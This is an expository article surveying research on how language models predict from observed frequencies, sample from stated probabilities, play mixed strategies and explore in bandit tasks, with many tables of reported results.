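A model given totals only has to compare 70 with 30 to find the more common outcome. With a list, it has to combine information from 100 separate outcomes.

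Attention can do part of this, but averaging over earlier tokens gives a proportion instead of a count. To write "70", the model also needs the length of the list. In a list of 100 flips, each flip changes the proportion by one percentage point, so the model's estimate of the proportion has to be accurate to within half a point. Longer lists require greater accuracy.

A program could count the heads by looping through the list. A transformer computes each token with a fixed number of layers, however long the list is, so it can only work through the outcomes one at a time by writing a running tally. GPT-4o mini's "62" and "48" look more like estimates that it presented as counts.

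An estimate is enough to make a single prediction from a 70/30 list. Any estimate above 50% heads leads to the same answer, so the model could be off by 15 percentage points and still choose heads, the more likely outcome, every time. This is how it could predict so well from lists it could not count.

Counting errors matter much more when the frequencies are close. In one task in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025), six tuned models had to name the most frequent outcome in a set of observations. The observations came from distributions with 12 to 54 possible outcomes, such as (A, C, E) or (B, D, F), and each set had five times as many observations as possible outcomes, so between 60 and 270.

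When the prompt gave the totals, five of the six models did well at 12 outcomes, and Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini did well at every size. The researchers then gave only these two the raw observations instead, because smaller models consistently failed in that format. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy with and without the ability to write and run Python code.

| What GPT-4.1-mini received | 12 outcomes | 27 outcomes | 36 outcomes | 54 outcomes |
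|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Raw observations | 87% | 71% | 55% | 28% |
| Raw observations and a code interpreter | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-4.1-mini could still judge a 70/30 coin correctly. With 12 outcomes, the most frequent one occurred 10 times in 60 observations and two others occurred 8 times each, so missing two occurrences of the most frequent outcome would produce a tie. With a coin that came up heads 70 times and tails 30, the model would have to count 20 heads as tails to reach a tie.

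Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the length of the list of observations. When Pournemat and colleagues kept the number of possible outcomes at 12 and added observations, accuracy still fell in both models.

The choice of words could also affect their results. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy depended heavily on whether the outcomes were, for example, fruits or car brands, while GPT-4.1-mini's barely changed. Reassigning the same frequencies among the same words could also change the result. To reduce this effect, the researchers used ten different assignments in each task.

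Zaroukian's list prompts had much less variety. Each prompt used the same list for all 20 responses, and the ball lists repeat the coin lists with the words changed, so the experiment includes only two orders of outcomes. In both, the last ten outcomes happen to contain exactly seven of the more common one. A model that copied the end of the list would therefore appear to be composing a 7/3 series. Ball and colleagues refer in their title to the fixed-effect fallacy, the mistake of treating the items in an experiment as if they represented all possible items. Shuffling the list for each response would avoid this.

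### What code and worked examples fix

When GPT-4.1-mini could use a code interpreter to count, its accuracy returned to the level it had reached with totals. Pournemat and colleagues conclude that the model's main limitation was counting reliably over long inputs, not reasoning about the task.

A code tool can count the outcomes in a list, but it does not determine how the model uses the totals. When GPT-4o mini had the totals from the start, its runs of ten predictions were no closer to maximising overall. Exact counts would probably have corrected its summaries without making it predict heads ten times in a row.

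Models can also make errors when they are given totals. Pournemat and colleagues asked for conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each value of X when Z is E, which requires selecting the relevant rows and adding them up. GPT-4o mini's estimates were exact with 12 outcomes, but with 54 their total variation distance from the correct distribution was 0.084. Including one smaller problem with a step-by-step solution in the prompt reduced this distance to 0.003, and reduced Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.198 to 0.082.

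When a question needed no such selection, GPT-4o mini converted totals into probabilities with an error of less than 0.001 at every size. An inability to understand "70 heads, 30 tails" therefore probably does not explain why it failed to maximise in Zaroukian's experiment.

### A quota instead of independent draws

Pournemat and colleagues also asked models to generate new samples from the observed distribution. GPT-4.1-mini strongly favoured the common outcomes when it generated one sample per prompt, but came close to the frequencies in the prompt when it generated a long series in a single reply. Zaroukian found the same contrast between one prediction and ten.

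Some of the series matched the target too closely to be random. Samples from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini had frequencies closer to the target than samples from Python's random number generator. For the distribution with 12 outcomes, 84 independent draws would differ from the target by a total variation distance of about 0.14 on average. A model that consistently gets closer than this is adjusting later outcomes based on earlier ones to match the target frequencies.

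The order of the samples supports this. Pournemat and colleagues calculated the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring values are uncorrelated and close to 0 when they are very similar. GPT-4o mini scored 0.64, the highest of the six models, and the others scored between 0.002 and 0.15. One small reasoning model wrote that it should shuffle its list but had no way to do so. The models often followed the order of outcomes in the prompt.

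A correctly filled quota would have produced exactly 70% in Zaroukian's runs of ten, but GPT-4o mini may be bad at filling quotas. On a skewed distribution taken from a mushroom dataset, its samples had a total variation distance of 0.287, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.111 for Llama-3.3-70B. It is unclear from these figures whether GPT-4o mini produced too many of the common outcomes, but an error of 0.11 to 0.14, as in the coin and ball predictions, would not be unusual for this model.

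### Choices from descriptions and from histories

Whether outcomes are presented as totals or as a list also affects decisions about money. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn them from experience. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 language models for a similar effect, which they call the description-history gap.

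Their models chose between two options, A and B. In the description format, the prompt stated each payoff and its probability. In the history format, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The study used three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 | 32.64 |
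| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues varied the histories, option orders and requests for explanation, which brought the total to 324 questions per model. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared the answers with those of 360 people and those of a hypothetical agent that always chooses the higher expected payoff.

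Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, behaved much like the payoff-maximising agent. Across both formats, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question was about gains or losses.

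All the leading commercial models chose less like the payoff-maximising agent when they saw histories instead of descriptions. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models greatly. Most of the open reasoning models also had large gaps between the two formats, so training a model to reason did not guarantee a small one. The people in the study, by contrast, chose more like the payoff-maximising agent when they saw histories.

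Pair 2 shows how a counting error could produce the gap. Option A is better on average when it pays out more than 70% of the time. A model that correctly reads 80% in a description would choose A, but if it estimated 65% from a list with 80 payouts, it would choose B. In pair 1, a model would have to notice differences of about one payout in 100.

Some of the difference between the formats may reflect correct choices, though, because a history is only a sample. In random histories of 100 payoffs from pair 1, option B would have the higher average almost half the time, even though A is slightly better in the long run. A model that calculated both averages correctly would choose B in those cases. A comparison between formats is fair only if the payoff-maximising agent also judges the options by the history that the model saw.

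Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula for how consistently each model chose the option it valued more:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the value the model appears to give an option, and β measures how consistently the model chooses the option it values more. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its chance of choosing that option approaches 100%. For DeepSeek-Chat's choices between gains, β fell from 181 with descriptions to 11 with histories. If the options differed in value by 0.02, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1, the model's chance of choosing the better one would fall from 97% to 55%. For DeepSeek-R1, β was 832 with descriptions and reached the highest value allowed, 1,000, with histories. The researchers advise caution with these estimates because different combinations of parameters can fit the same choices.

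They argue that long inputs do not cause the gap, because a list of 100 payoffs is a small part of the text these models can process, and many models came closer to the payoff-maximising agent with 100 payoffs than with 20. A longer history is a more reliable sample, so it can lead to better choices even when the model reads it less accurately. This result and Pournemat and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as lists grow can therefore both be true. A fair test of the effect of length would repeat the same 20 payoffs five times, which makes the list longer without changing the proportions.

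### Is it training or written reasoning?

Ge and colleagues compared related open models, such as the conversational and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and identified training for mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the two groups. They found no systematic effect of the later tuning stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, and suggest that the initial supervised fine-tuning separates the two groups.

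Their figures for histories are less clear on this point. In all three Olmo 3 models for which they report each stage, the fitted β for gains rose after DPO. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it rose from 21.7 to the maximum of 1,000. With descriptions, it was already at the maximum after supervised fine-tuning. Later tuning may therefore have mattered more when the model had to infer the odds from a history.

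Reasoning models also write more before they answer, which gives them a chance to count. Ge and colleagues asked for a brief mathematical explanation in some prompts, and this often made conversational models less rational than a one-sentence explanation did. However, the prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could name its option first and do the mathematics too late to affect the choice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of explaining before and after deciding.

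Li and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that it matters whether a model counts before it answers. Lists and totals had nearly the same effect on the models they tested once the models had written out the counts in their reasoning. GPT-4o mini also wrote its counts first, but they were wrong, so this step helps only if the model counts accurately. Testing the same conversational model twice, once asking it to tally each history before choosing and once giving it the correct tally, would show how much of the gap comes from counting and how much from how it weighs the payoffs.

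## Drawing outcomes at random from stated probabilities

When the prompt states the probabilities, counting errors don't affect the model's answers. Suppose a user asks a model to choose heads with a probability of 70% and tails with a probability of 30%. The model doesn't have to infer or predict anything, only to answer heads about 70 times in 100. Matching lowers accuracy in a prediction task, but it is the correct behaviour here, and a model that maximises by always answering heads has failed to follow the instruction.

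Researchers test whether a model can draw outcomes at stated probabilities, such as 70% heads, either with independent requests, each in a new conversation, or by asking for a list of draws in one reply. With independent requests, the model can't see its earlier draws to correct an imbalance. The token probability of heads therefore has to be about 70% or, if the model reasons first, about 70% of its lines of reasoning have to end in heads. In a list, the model can balance its earlier draws, so even a model that starts every list with heads can reach the right share by adding tails later, but its draws are then no longer independent.

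### An audit of 11 models

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 distributions ranging from a 70/30 coin to curves with frequent extreme values. For each distribution, a model produced 1,000 samples in a single reply and another 1,000 in separate requests. It passed if a statistical test showed no significant difference between its samples and the target at the 1% level.

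The median pass rate for lists was 7%, or one of the 15 distributions, and the best model, GPT-4o, passed six. On independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the coin.

The coin results suggest that some models went wrong in separate requests by always giving the more common outcome. With two outcomes, the distance that Zhao and colleagues report is the gap between the model's share of heads and the reference share. Six models had a gap of 0.31 or 0.32 in separate requests, which is about what a model would get by always giving the more common outcome. In lists, no gap was larger than 0.16, and three models passed.

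Pass rates depend heavily on the number of samples. With 1,000 draws, a test at this level rejects a 70/30 coin if the share of heads is off by about 4 percentage points. With 100 draws, the share has to be off by about 12 points. A failed test can therefore reflect a small error, though an error of 30 points would fail at either sample size. The test also ignores order, so passing it doesn't prove that the draws are random. For example, a list that repeated seven heads and three tails 100 times would pass.

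Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 samples and found that the match to the stated probabilities improved with length at first, then worsened in lists of more than 1,000. They suggest that a model can correct early imbalances, but that deviations eventually build up faster than it corrects them.

The same failures appear in ordinary writing tasks. Asked to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer placed at random, GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 54.6% of the time and in position A 4.5% of the time. In another test, models wrote image descriptions of people in coats and were meant to use seven colours equally often. Llama-3.3-70B made 96% of the coats green.

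### Favourite numbers and the order of options

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Gemini models to draw from sets of equally likely values, one draw per request. The models produced some numbers, such as 7 and 42, more often than others. When the researchers turned off written reasoning and asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3 produced 42 every time.

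Forbidding a model's most common answer doesn't remove its bias. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of requests.

The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. Given the set "left, right, up, down, fire", models in Gu and colleagues' experiments tended to choose "up". When "up" and "down" came first in the list, they tended to choose "left" and "right". If the models had preferred the word "up" itself, they would have kept choosing it, so this looks more like a preference for a position in the list.

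Gu and colleagues found, as in West and Potts' experiment, that tuned models had stronger preferences than base models. They measured the token probabilities models gave each digit when generating a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off. The tuned reasoning version of OLMo3-7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, whereas the base model gave every digit between 6% and 14%.

Such preferences are costly if someone can exploit them. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a model guarded four servers and could inspect one per request, and the prompt told it to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the model's habits attacks the server it inspects least, and succeeds with probability

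1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

Inspecting the servers equally limits the attacker's success rate to 75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time, so the attacker would succeed in 99.9% of attempts by targeting server D.

### Describing a distribution without drawing from it

Gu and colleagues found that models described the target distributions correctly in their reasoning but failed to sample from them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured this gap by asking GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. GPT-4o chose A every time. It switched to B when the probabilities were reversed, so it was reading the instruction and maximising, that is, choosing the more probable option. When asked in a single request to describe the distribution, it correctly answered 70% A and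 30% B.

Across five distributions, GPT-4o's draws had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from the target, while its descriptions were off by only 0.03. However, the prompt had already stated the probabilities, so the model could copy them into its descriptions. The study included a better test using 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the prompt did not contain the distribution and the model had to know how people answer. When GPT-4o played 100 different people and answered each question once per person, the distance from the real results was 0.46. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. The model therefore had useful knowledge of the distributions that its individual answers did not reflect.

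Rewording the request hardly helped. Across seven variations, including ones with examples, feedback on earlier results and a warning about bias, the average distance never fell below 0.43. Telling the model to follow a sampling procedure also failed. In principle, it could pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number is below 0.7. But the numbers GPT-4o picked had an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of only 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniformly random numbers. If they followed a bell curve, about 91% would be below 0.7, so a correctly followed procedure would still choose A more than 70% of the time.

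The study also compared base and tuned versions of three small models. Averaged over five targets, the distance was about 0.2 for each base model and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned versions. In OLMo-2, it grew with every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.44. When the researchers applied only part of tuning's weight change to a base model, the distance grew with the size of the change. Additional pretraining on code, by contrast, did not make Qwen2.5 worse.

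The one clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the 70/30 target, where the tuned version was off by only 2 percentage points and the base model by 15. On a fair coin, the same tuned model was off by 41 points.

### Why an 80/20 test gave a better result

In an informal experiment from 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better than most of the models above. The prompt specified 100 independent queries, with 80% to be answered A and 20% B. It also included the start of the reply, so the next token had to be A or B. The probability of the token A roughly followed the target, at 80% and at other percentages, and GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. However, Zaroukian cites a 2024 test by Ravenscroft in which a model overused the more common term when asked for an 80/20 split.

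These two results may not conflict. The probabilities in the first experiment followed a slight S-shaped curve around the target, so they tended to exaggerate the larger share. This mild boosting can look like a good match on a graph of probabilities and like overuse in a count of answers.

GPT-4o's 200 identical answers are harder to reconcile with GPT-4's success. The 2024 experimenters told the model that each query was one of 100, gave a target for the whole set and left no room for reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also different models, and may have been tuned differently. None of the rewordings fixed GPT-4o, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation. The 2024 success also depended on the task. When the experimenters asked for a certain percentage of wrong answers to simple addition problems, GPT-4 followed the target less closely, and GPT-3.5 much less closely.

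In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) found that independent draws were more accurate than lists, the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' result. They mostly tested base models from the original LLaMA family and put up to ten examples from the target distribution in the prompt. More examples generally reduced the error. The one instruction-tuned model, Alpaca-7B, had larger errors.

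Renda and colleagues also calculated the exact probability of every possible answer for the independent draws, but generated the lists with settings that removed unlikely tokens and penalised repetition. This difference favoured the independent draws. Zhao and colleagues gave no examples and counted finished answers, mostly from tuned models, which tend to give one answer most of the time when their earlier answers are not in the prompt.

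### Mixed strategies in a game

In some games, a player does best by choosing at random with particular probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested separately whether models can find the right probabilities and whether they can act on them. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In the game, two players choose at the same time. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's.

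| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u was a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000, and k was 2, 4 or 8. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so each must make the other indifferent between their two choices. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's expected prize is pu + (1 − p)2u from Left and 2pu + (1 − p)u from Right. These are equal only at p = 1/2, whatever k is. The same calculation for Row shows that Column should play Left with probability 1/k. Raising Row's prize should therefore change only Column's behaviour.

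The models responded to their own prize instead. When k was 8 and they wrote out their reasoning, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that an earlier study found in people. An opponent who expected Top could always play Right and earn 2u, a third more than the 1.5u available at equilibrium.

Many of the models could state the theory. In a sample of replies for k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma and Qwen always calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then gave reasons for choosing a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that at equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". This reasoning has some merit in a single game, because both actions have the same expected payoff at equilibrium. It fails when many users rely on the same model, because an opponent can learn the model's choice from one game and exploit it in the next.

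### Ten decisions with a record

The second task had no opponent or prizes. The prompt instructed the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. The study used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. It also varied the letters and their order, which produced 12 versions of the prompt for each probability.

When the models reasoned in writing and the probabilities were unequal, they all came close to maximising, which means always choosing the more likely letter. Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time, while Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose the named letter 56% of the time, even when the prompt gave that letter a probability of 1%.

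Next, each model made ten decisions in a row, either with or without a record of its earlier choices. The record seemed to help all six models when the target was 50%.

| Model | Share of the named letter without the record | Share with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
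| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 88% | 65% |

But all the models except Nemotron reached these shares by alternating. They switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent draws would switch in 50%. An opponent who always guessed that the model would switch would be right just as often, even if the model chose each letter exactly half the time overall. Nemotron switched in only 41% of decisions, and its share remained well above the target.

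The counts were also too regular for independent draws. All 48 of Gemma's sequences and 46 of Qwen's contained exactly five of each letter. Ten independent draws split evenly about a quarter of the time, so about 12 of the 48 sequences should have done so. At a target of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen in 41, where independent draws would again give about 12. This regularity makes late choices predictable, because once a model has chosen the named letter three times, an observer can expect every remaining choice to be the other letter.

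Only Gemma and Qwen filled quotas when the probabilities were unequal. The other four models kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time, even though the record showed they had rarely or never chosen the other.

Averaging over different prompts can hide a bias here too, as it could in Zaroukian's experiment. When k was 2 in the game, Gemma played the action listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Half the prompts listed Top first, so its overall share of Top was exactly 50%, although anyone who saw the prompt could predict its choice. In the single-choice version of the drawing task, Gemini chose the named letter 51% of the time when the target was 50%, but its share was 35% when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

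### Giving the model a random number

Giving models a random number from an outside source largely fixes their errors in the drawing task. *Do Language Models Mix?* gave the models a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1 and let them decide how to use it. They used it in nearly every drawing decision, usually by choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3, about what chance alone would produce.

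The tool was less effective in the game, where the models had to decide whether to randomise. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when k was 2, but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8. With the tool available, an opponent who learned each model's habits could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. Against Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

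Gu and colleagues also found that models can turn a supplied random number into a draw. To choose among seven equally likely colours, a model can multiply the number by 7 and round down. The number 0.639 gives 4, which selects the fifth colour when counting from zero. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion weights passed a statistical test on draws from ten equally likely digits, but passing for draws from a bell curve required 8 billion.

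Letting a model run code does not guarantee random draws. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write Python to draw the number, but the results were not random, apparently because the environment started the generator from the same seed in every request. The generator calculates its numbers from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Asking the models to use the current time as the seed helped, although Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

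### Extracting randomness from a string

Seed-based prompts try to replace an outside source of randomness with the random sampling that decoding already uses to choose each token. A single token produces outcomes at the stated probabilities only if the model assigns it exactly the right probability, but a string of many tokens can contain enough randomness even if every token is biased.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a random string and use it to make the choice. The model works out the method itself. For a 70/30 coin, it might proceed as follows:

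1. It writes a string, such as k7Qm.
2. It replaces each character with its number in a standard code, here 107, 55, 81 and 109.
3. It adds the numbers to get 352, divides by 10 and keeps the remainder, 2.
4. It answers heads for remainders from 0 to 6 and tails for 7 to 9, so the answer is heads.

Adding the codes of many characters reduces the effect of their individual biases. Suppose each character has a 70% chance of an odd code, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of n codes is odd then differs from 50% by ½ × 0.4ⁿ, which is 20 percentage points for one character, 1.3 for four and 0.005 for ten. For unequal probabilities, models often used a more complex method called a rolling hash. It multiplies each code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the result also depends on the characters' order.

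Misaki and Akiba tested five models on a coin with a 30% chance of heads, using ten sets of 100 requests. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The table shows this divergence multiplied by 1,000. Always answering tails would give a value of 117 in the table.

| Model | Plain request | String seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
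| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |

A conventional random number generator scored 1.9, so DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were about as good as real random draws. GPT-4o also improved greatly, although it had failed in another study when told to follow a sampling procedure. This is probably because a long string contains more randomness than a single number the model picks. The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors, where the model roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns.

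Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion weights often make mistakes in the arithmetic. A model may also use only the first character of its string, which brings back the bias in how it chooses that character. If the model writes the same string every time, no calculation can make the outcomes vary.

That last problem occurs in practice. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". When they also asked six models for random strings from an alphabet of 95 characters, all six strongly favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95.

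Their solution is to compare two strings:

1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. At each position, it writes 1 if the character in the first string has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to get a number between 0 and 1.
4. It converts this number into a draw from the target distribution.

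With four characters instead of 16, comparing k7Qm with R9zb gives the digits 1001, which is binary for 9, and 9/16 is 0.56. For a 70/30 coin, any number below 0.7 means heads.

The comparison cancels a bias that both strings share. If the model tends to pick characters with high codes, it does so in both strings, so either character is equally likely to be higher. Ties still introduce a bias because they always count as 0. If c is the chance of a tie, the chance of a 1 is (1 − c)/2. With ties at 10% of positions, the chance of a 1 is 45%, and the final number tends to be too low. The argument also assumes that the strings are independent, but the model has the first string in its context when it writes the second.

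Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the target. The dual-seed method had the smallest gap in 24 of 25 cases. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6's gap fell from 0.72 with a plain request to 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two. Even 0.14 is more than chance would explain, since the gap for 200 truly random draws is below 0.096 about 95% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's gap was below 0.096 on all five distributions, and Claude Opus 4.6's on none.

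The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Misaki and Akiba designed their method for choosing from a list of options, and Guo and colleagues limited the strings in their test of it to 16 characters. But two strings also worked better than one on a task with four options. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it made C the correct answer in 64% of them after a plain request, 38% with one string and 25% with two.

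Most of the remaining error came from the strings and the comparison, not the later arithmetic. The method also requires far more text than a direct answer. Guo and colleagues warn against using it for passwords or encryption keys, because someone who knows the prompt and the model could predict the strings.

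## Choosing for reward after a history of outcomes

When a model chooses for reward, its choices can change the evidence it sees next, whereas a model predicting coin flips sees the same flips whatever it predicts. In a bandit task, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible. In most versions the player sees only the payoff of the option it picked, so each choice also determines which option it learns about.

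In a bandit task, a language model reads a list of earlier choices and payoffs, then names its next choice. The list shows both how often the player chose each option and how well each option paid. A list of coin flips shows only how often each side came up. If most flips were heads, a model that copies the most common word and a model that picks the most likely outcome will both answer "heads". A bandit history can separate copying from maximising, because the option chosen most often may pay the least.

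### A common option that pays badly

Suppose a player has pressed three buttons a total of ten times:

| Button | Presses | Average payoff | Average plus exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Blue | 2 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Green | 1 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

A model that copies the most frequent action presses red, the worst button so far. A greedy player presses blue, which has the highest average. The last column comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, a standard strategy for bandits, which scores each option as

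average payoff + C × √(log t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses, n is the number of presses of that button, and C (0.5 in the table) sets how much the player explores. UCB presses green because a single press is weak evidence and green could be better than blue.

Matching can mean different things in this setting. A model that matched the frequencies of past actions would press red 70% of the time. One that chose buttons in proportion to their average payoffs would press red 9% of the time, blue 55% and green 36%. Thompson sampling chooses each button with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. This kind of matching is useful because it explores while the evidence is weak and approaches maximising as the evidence grows.

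### Frequency bias

In ordinary play the two statistics tend to agree, because a player who learns chooses good options more often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, separated them by constructing the histories. They used tuned Gemma 2 models, released by Google in 2024, and a game with ten coloured buttons.

1. A random player made between 2 and 10 choices.
2. The researchers repeated the last of these choices up to 100 more times in the history.
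3. They measured the probability that the model gave to each of the ten buttons as its next choice.

They then sorted the model's choices into three groups. A "frequent" choice was the button that appeared most often, a "greedy" choice was the one with the highest average payoff among those already tried, and "other" covered the rest. A button that was both counted as greedy, so a frequent choice meant passing over a button with a higher average payoff.

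The model with 2 billion weights made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. As the repetitions increased, the small model became more certain and the large one became less certain.

Schmied and colleagues attribute frequency bias to pretraining, because systems trained to imitate recorded behaviour also tend to copy earlier actions. The attention heads that copy earlier tokens could produce the bias, but the study did not look inside the models, and it used only 25 starting histories and one model family. The difference between 96% and 14% is too large to dismiss for those reasons, but the model size at which the bias fades could differ in other families.

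### Greediness

A greedy player also repeats its choices, but it does so because it always picks the option with the best results so far. In the example above, it would abandon red for blue and might then never learn whether green was better.

Schmied and colleagues measured exploration by counting how many different buttons a model tried in 50 rounds. When the models reasoned in writing before choosing among ten buttons, the smallest Gemma model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models did most of their exploring in the first ten rounds. The largest model had mostly overcome frequency bias, but it was still greedy, favouring the best button it had found so far over untried ones.

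Much of the problem was that the models collected too little evidence, rather than using it badly. When they had to try every button once at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as UCB. In another test, it was asked to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it usually chose the best of the buttons it had already tried, and chose the optimal button only 21% of the time.

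Changing the labels from colours to numbers also raised the share of the ten options that the largest model tried from 65% to almost 90%. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested newer models with helpful or misleading option names. The table shows results after nine rounds with three options. Regret is the payoff lost by not choosing the best option, scaled so that 0 means no loss.

| Model and game | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Options tried, misleading names |
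|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, plain bandit | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, plain bandit | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

In the clothing game, OLMo started with the option that had the most promising name and never tried another. That was a reasonable first choice, but it should have tested the others. This differs slightly from greedily choosing the option with the best record so far, because OLMo had no other record to compare. Gemini explored more, but its regret in the plain bandit with five options and misleading names rose to 0.60.

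### What training on rewards changes

If pretraining causes frequency bias, training on rewards should reduce it. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model on the payoffs from its own games, having it write out its reasoning before each choice. In histories with up to 10 repetitions, frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%, but they remained common in histories with many repetitions.

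Training made the model choose the frequent button less often, but it only slightly increased how often the model chose the button with the best record. "Other" choices rose from 8% to 35%, so these greedy choices can only have risen from about 22% to 30%. Some of the "other" choices may have been useful exploration and some may have been mistakes.

In ordinary play with ten buttons, training that rewarded only payoffs raised the share of buttons the small model tried from about 40% to about 50%. Adding a bonus during training for choosing an untried button raised it to 70%.

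In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that higher average payoffs can come with a greater risk of giving up on the best option. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on games of 50 rounds and tested them on games of up to 300. The prompt gave the number of times each option had been chosen and its average payoff, so the models did not have to count. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-weight model in games with five options.

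| Player | Average payoff | Chose the best option | Chose greedily | Never chose the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Model trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
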